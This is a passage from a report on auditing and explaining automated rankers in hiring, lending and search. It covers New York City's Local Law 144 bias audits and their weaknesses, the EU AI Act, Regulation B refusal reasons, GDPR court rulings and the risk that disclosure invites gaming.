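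Applicants usually see nothing. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require published bias audits of commercial software, was meant to help them. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" has had to have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

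The law covers only some ranking tools. *§ 5-300 Definitions*, in the Rules of the City of New York, mentions rankings explicitly but counts a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law does not apply if a manager gives the ranking and the interview equal weight. A computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs and their importance. The college's formula would therefore appear to be exempt because people chose its weights, even though it alone decides who gets an interview.

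Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 percent of them use software to track applicants. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, since the employer may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named for this problem.

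The audits use the same impact ratio as FairAware, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. They report it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. If a tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the sample median.

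An audit can follow this procedure, or come close to it, and still miss a large disparity, as these invented cases show.

| Problem | Example | Published ratio | Ratio that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median is not the real cut-off | Of 50 men and 50 women, 25 of each score above the median, but the ten people interviewed are nine men and one woman | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Data from several employers | Two employers each have 100 men and 100 women. One advances 40 men and 20 women, the other 20 men and 40 women | 1.00 | 0.50 at each employer |
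| Applicants of unknown sex | 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex | 0.80 | Between 0.67 and 1.00 if all 20 were women |
| Wrong comparison group | Three groups advance at rates of 60, 50 and 40 percent, and the auditor divides 40 by 50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The first problem is the most serious for a ranking because employers choose from the top. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities at every point in the score distribution, much as FairSight's chart shows them for every possible cut-off.

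An auditor may pool data from every employer that uses the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains none of its own applicants. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to include results from the same analyses.

Missing data affected 83 percent of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. They calculated how much it could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x more applicants did not state their group, then

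s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Allowing for this, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. This worst case assigns all the missing applicants to whichever group is being examined, though they can't belong to every group at once. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28 percent, which is a better guide to how often the problem could matter.

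In 54 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor uses the group with the highest rate as the comparison group. Even with the ratios as published, 53 percent of the audits had at least one below 0.8, always for race or for race and sex combined. *Null Compliance* reported on an earlier and smaller collection, in which 96 percent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and the 53 percent includes any audit with even one below 0.8.

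A high ratio also doesn't show whether the ranker picks good candidates, because a ranker that chose at random would have ratios close to 1. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose "test data" were scores from a random-number function, so those audits didn't measure the tool. One objector in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* had warned that an audit based only on these ratios would be misleading because it ignores whether the scores are valid.

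### What auditors and the city can see

Local Law 144 gives auditors no right of access to the ranker, and auditors seldom state in their published audits what access they had. Auditors interviewed by researchers had trouble getting even the data they needed. An auditor who has only counts of applicants by group can calculate the ratios and their bounds but can't find out which attribute causes a disparity.

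Gerchick and colleagues suggest an arrangement that Casper and colleagues proposed, in which an auditor runs any test through a remote interface without seeing the model's parameters. This access would be enough for most of the methods in the earlier sections, such as estimating how much each attribute contributes to a rank, measuring local stability near the cut-off, and swapping names on real applications.

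For the first two years the city hardly enforced the law. DLA Piper describes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

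The department has since agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. A demonstration could be more informative than the published ratios if the inspectors chose the tests and supplied the résumés.

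### Hiring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The maker will have to document the system, examine its data for bias, keep logs, and give employers the information they need to interpret its output. The employer will have to put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell candidates that it uses the system. National authorities will be able to demand the documentation and data and, if those aren't enough, the source code.

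These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The delay covers employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

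The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. This right depends on the high-risk classification, so a rejected candidate probably can't use it before December 2027.

The Act covers more of the system than New York's law does, but it is less specific about measurement. It requires no ratio, cut-off or stability test, so much will depend on technical standards and on what each maker chooses to report. Its preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the college's formula would probably fall outside this law too. That is odd, because a hand-written formula is the easiest kind of ranker to examine.

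### Contextual transparency on LinkedIn Recruiter

In *Introducing contextual transparency for automated decision systems*, Sloane, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2023) propose a label designed to help recruiters during a search, when an annual audit is little use. Their example is LinkedIn Recruiter, where recruiters type a query such as "nurse AND paediatric NOT agency" and get a ranked list of people.

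NYU Tandon's *Better transparency* describes three steps for designing the label. The designers first interview people in the profession to learn how they use the ranker and what they need to know. They then work out how the ranker turns its inputs into a list. Last, they decide what the information should help people achieve, such as a more diverse pool of candidates. In the interviews, recruiters said they did not blindly trust the ranking. They checked the results, went back and changed keywords, and complained that the lack of transparency made it harder to recruit for diversity.

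The resulting label extends the "recipe" and "ingredients" of Yang and colleagues' nutritional label. Its passive part describes how the ranker works in general, and its active part changes with each query. The active part looks more useful because a recruiter can respond to it at once. It might show that "NOT agency" excluded 300 nurses, several of whom would otherwise have been in the top ten. Recruiters can also check this themselves by deleting the term and searching again, but they need the platform's help to work out what belongs in the passive part.

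Sloane and colleagues present the label as a prototype. They suggest evaluating it with interviews, diaries and, where possible, a comparison of recruiters with and without it. Only the comparison could show whether the label changes whom recruiters contact.

Simpson and colleagues apply the same idea to the choice of product. Their TARAI Index is a public database of recruiting software. It records what each product does, what its maker claims, the assumptions built into it and how clearly the maker explains the AI. They point out that recruiting is a series of decisions involving people and programs, from advertising a job to checking references. An audit of one ranker can therefore miss a disparity that arose earlier, when another program determined who would see the advertisement.

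### Lending: cut-offs and reasons for refusal

A lender's program usually scores each applicant by their risk of default, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off. Suppose the college's scores were credit scores and the cut-off were 4.2. Bob, Cal, Dia, Eli and Fay would all get loans, and the tie between Eli and Fay would no longer matter. One more essay mark would get Kat a loan, although it would leave Kat sixth for interviews. A new applicant with full marks would displace Eli from the interviews, but everyone who qualified for a loan would still get one.

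If the cut-off is fixed, applicants can learn most of what they want to know from an explanation of their score. How secure they are depends on how far their score is from the cut-off, not from the next person's score. But applicants compete with each other if the lender has a limited sum to lend, as in the FairSight example with 45 loans for 250 people, or if it moves the cut-off according to who applies.

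Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

These reasons are a simple kind of attribution. Under the commentary, the lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The choice can change which reasons the lender gives. Leo, with a score of 3.8, would be refused a loan. Compared with all eight applicants, each of Leo's three marks lowers his score by 0.10 points, so the essay is as good a reason as the others. Compared with Eli and Fay, who only just pass, his GPA and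 SAT lower it by 0.20 points each and his essay doesn't lower it at all. The second comparison is more useful to Leo because it is closer to what approval required.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have given borrowers rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. These rights do not depend on the AI Act. The first ruling, in December 2023, concerned Schufa, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An agency therefore can't avoid its obligations by saying that the bank makes the decision.

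The second ruling came in February 2025, after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula would not meet this standard, because the customer could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

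That is a sensitivity analysis of one person's data, and it gives a refused borrower more specific information than the American list of reasons. Kat's lender could say that one more essay mark would have meant approval, while a list of reasons would only name the essay. The analysis can still mislead if the person can't change the attribute, or if changing it would alter others.

The lender has the formula and the data, so it can run all the tests in this report, and a bank supervisor can ask to see the results. Outside researchers have much less. In the United States they can use public records of mortgage applications, which show who was refused but leave out credit scores. A surrogate trained on these records can therefore show where refusals are unusually common but not why.

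### Search: main parameters and platform data

Anyone can query a search engine, so a website's owner can edit a page and later check whether its ranking has changed. But it is hard to tell whether the edit caused the change, because competing pages also change, results can differ by place and user, and the company may alter the ranker in the meantime. CREDENCE can find the smallest edit that moves a document because it works on a fixed collection. On a live search engine, the owner would need to repeat the test and leave some similar pages unedited for comparison.

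A 2019 EU regulation on platforms and their business users requires search engines to publish, in plain language, the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. (The European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025, so it may no longer be in force.) The Digital Services Act of 2022 puts a similar duty on online platforms that recommend content. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user.

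A list of main parameters is much less informative than a formula. A website's owner could learn from it that links and page quality matter, but not how far one more link would move a page. At best, an analyst can use the list to decide what to vary first.

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must give approved researchers access to data, including non-public data, for studies of systemic risks in the EU. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. If a request covers records of what people were shown, researchers could measure how much exposure different groups of sources receive, or train a surrogate on far more lists than an outsider could collect. With only these records, they still couldn't change an input and rerun the ranker.

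Regulators have stronger powers and can require these companies to explain the design, logic and testing of their ranking systems. They have had to enforce even researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros for several violations, including obstructing that access.

### Have these tools changed a ranker in use?

None of the published accounts of LineUp, TRIVEA, FairSight, ShaRP and the other tools in this report documents an employer, lender or search company changing its ranker because of what the tool revealed. The accounts describe demonstrations, expert feedback and experiments. Companies may make such changes without publishing them, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it never happens. Still, claims about the tools' practical benefits rest mostly on laboratory results.

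The closest case in search is Google's internal debugging tool, but the court exhibit describing it does not identify a particular change that resulted from its use. In hiring, Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting program after its own staff found that it was biased against women.

The Global Innovation Index is a better example of sensitivity analysis as a routine check on a published ranking, because it has an annual audit and a stricter rule on missing data. But its publisher invites the audit and the index ranks economies, so its situation differs somewhat from that of a vendor whose customers and candidates have conflicting interests.

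### Does disclosure invite gaming?

Owners often object, reasonably, that people will exploit whatever they learn about a ranker. Someone who knows that a social network counts replies for much more than likes has good reason to write posts that provoke replies. The testing tools can also help a manipulator, as in Xie and colleagues' test on political blogs.

Disclosure does more harm when the attribute is easy to fake. A student who learns that the SAT counts for 40 percent can study harder for it, which the college may welcome. A job applicant who learns that a ranker counts the word "SQL" can add it to a résumé in a minute. Disclosure then exposes an existing weakness, and verifying the skill is a better remedy than withholding the information. Publishers of university rankings already query the data they receive and can drop a university that does not meet their requirements, though Yuan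 and colleagues note that outsiders can't see these exchanges.

Secrecy also favours people who can guess what a ranker rewards, or pay for expert help, over an individual job applicant. It doesn't stop people who can experiment, as the doctored biography in Rezk and colleagues' workshops shows.

The law mostly handles objections to disclosure by varying who sees what. The 2019 regulation does not require search engines to disclose algorithms, or details that would with reasonable certainty let people deceive or harm consumers by manipulating results. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This compromise is sensible because an auditor needs to run thousands of tests on a ranker, while a rejected candidate mainly needs to know what decided one case,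 which reveals much less about the formula.

### Can a vendor choose a flattering explanation?

A vendor can change an explanation without changing the ranker, for example by choosing a different outcome or comparison. It can also retrain the ranker until the attributions look harmless. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which someone tries different data or models and reports the best-looking results.

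The New York audits show how this could happen. Some test data produced identical selection rates for every group. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare them. None of this proves that anyone intended to mislead, but readers couldn't tell from the audits whether anyone did.

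Regulators can fix the audit method before anyone sees the results. New York did this in part by prescribing the impact ratio, which stops auditors from choosing a more favorable measure. But it left the choice of data open and set the cut-off at the median, which few employers use. A better rule would require the employer's own data and actual cut-off wherever there are enough applicants, and an explanation of anything left out. Gerchick and colleagues also propose that employers file every audit in a public archive and keep old versions available.

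The best check on an individual explanation is a test that the vendor doesn't control. The employer can edit the résumé to remove the stated fault, as in the SQL test described earlier. An explanation can pass this test and still omit a factor, such as a penalty for a career break, so the employer should also vary attributes that the explanation doesn't mention, starting with those a vendor would least want to disclose.
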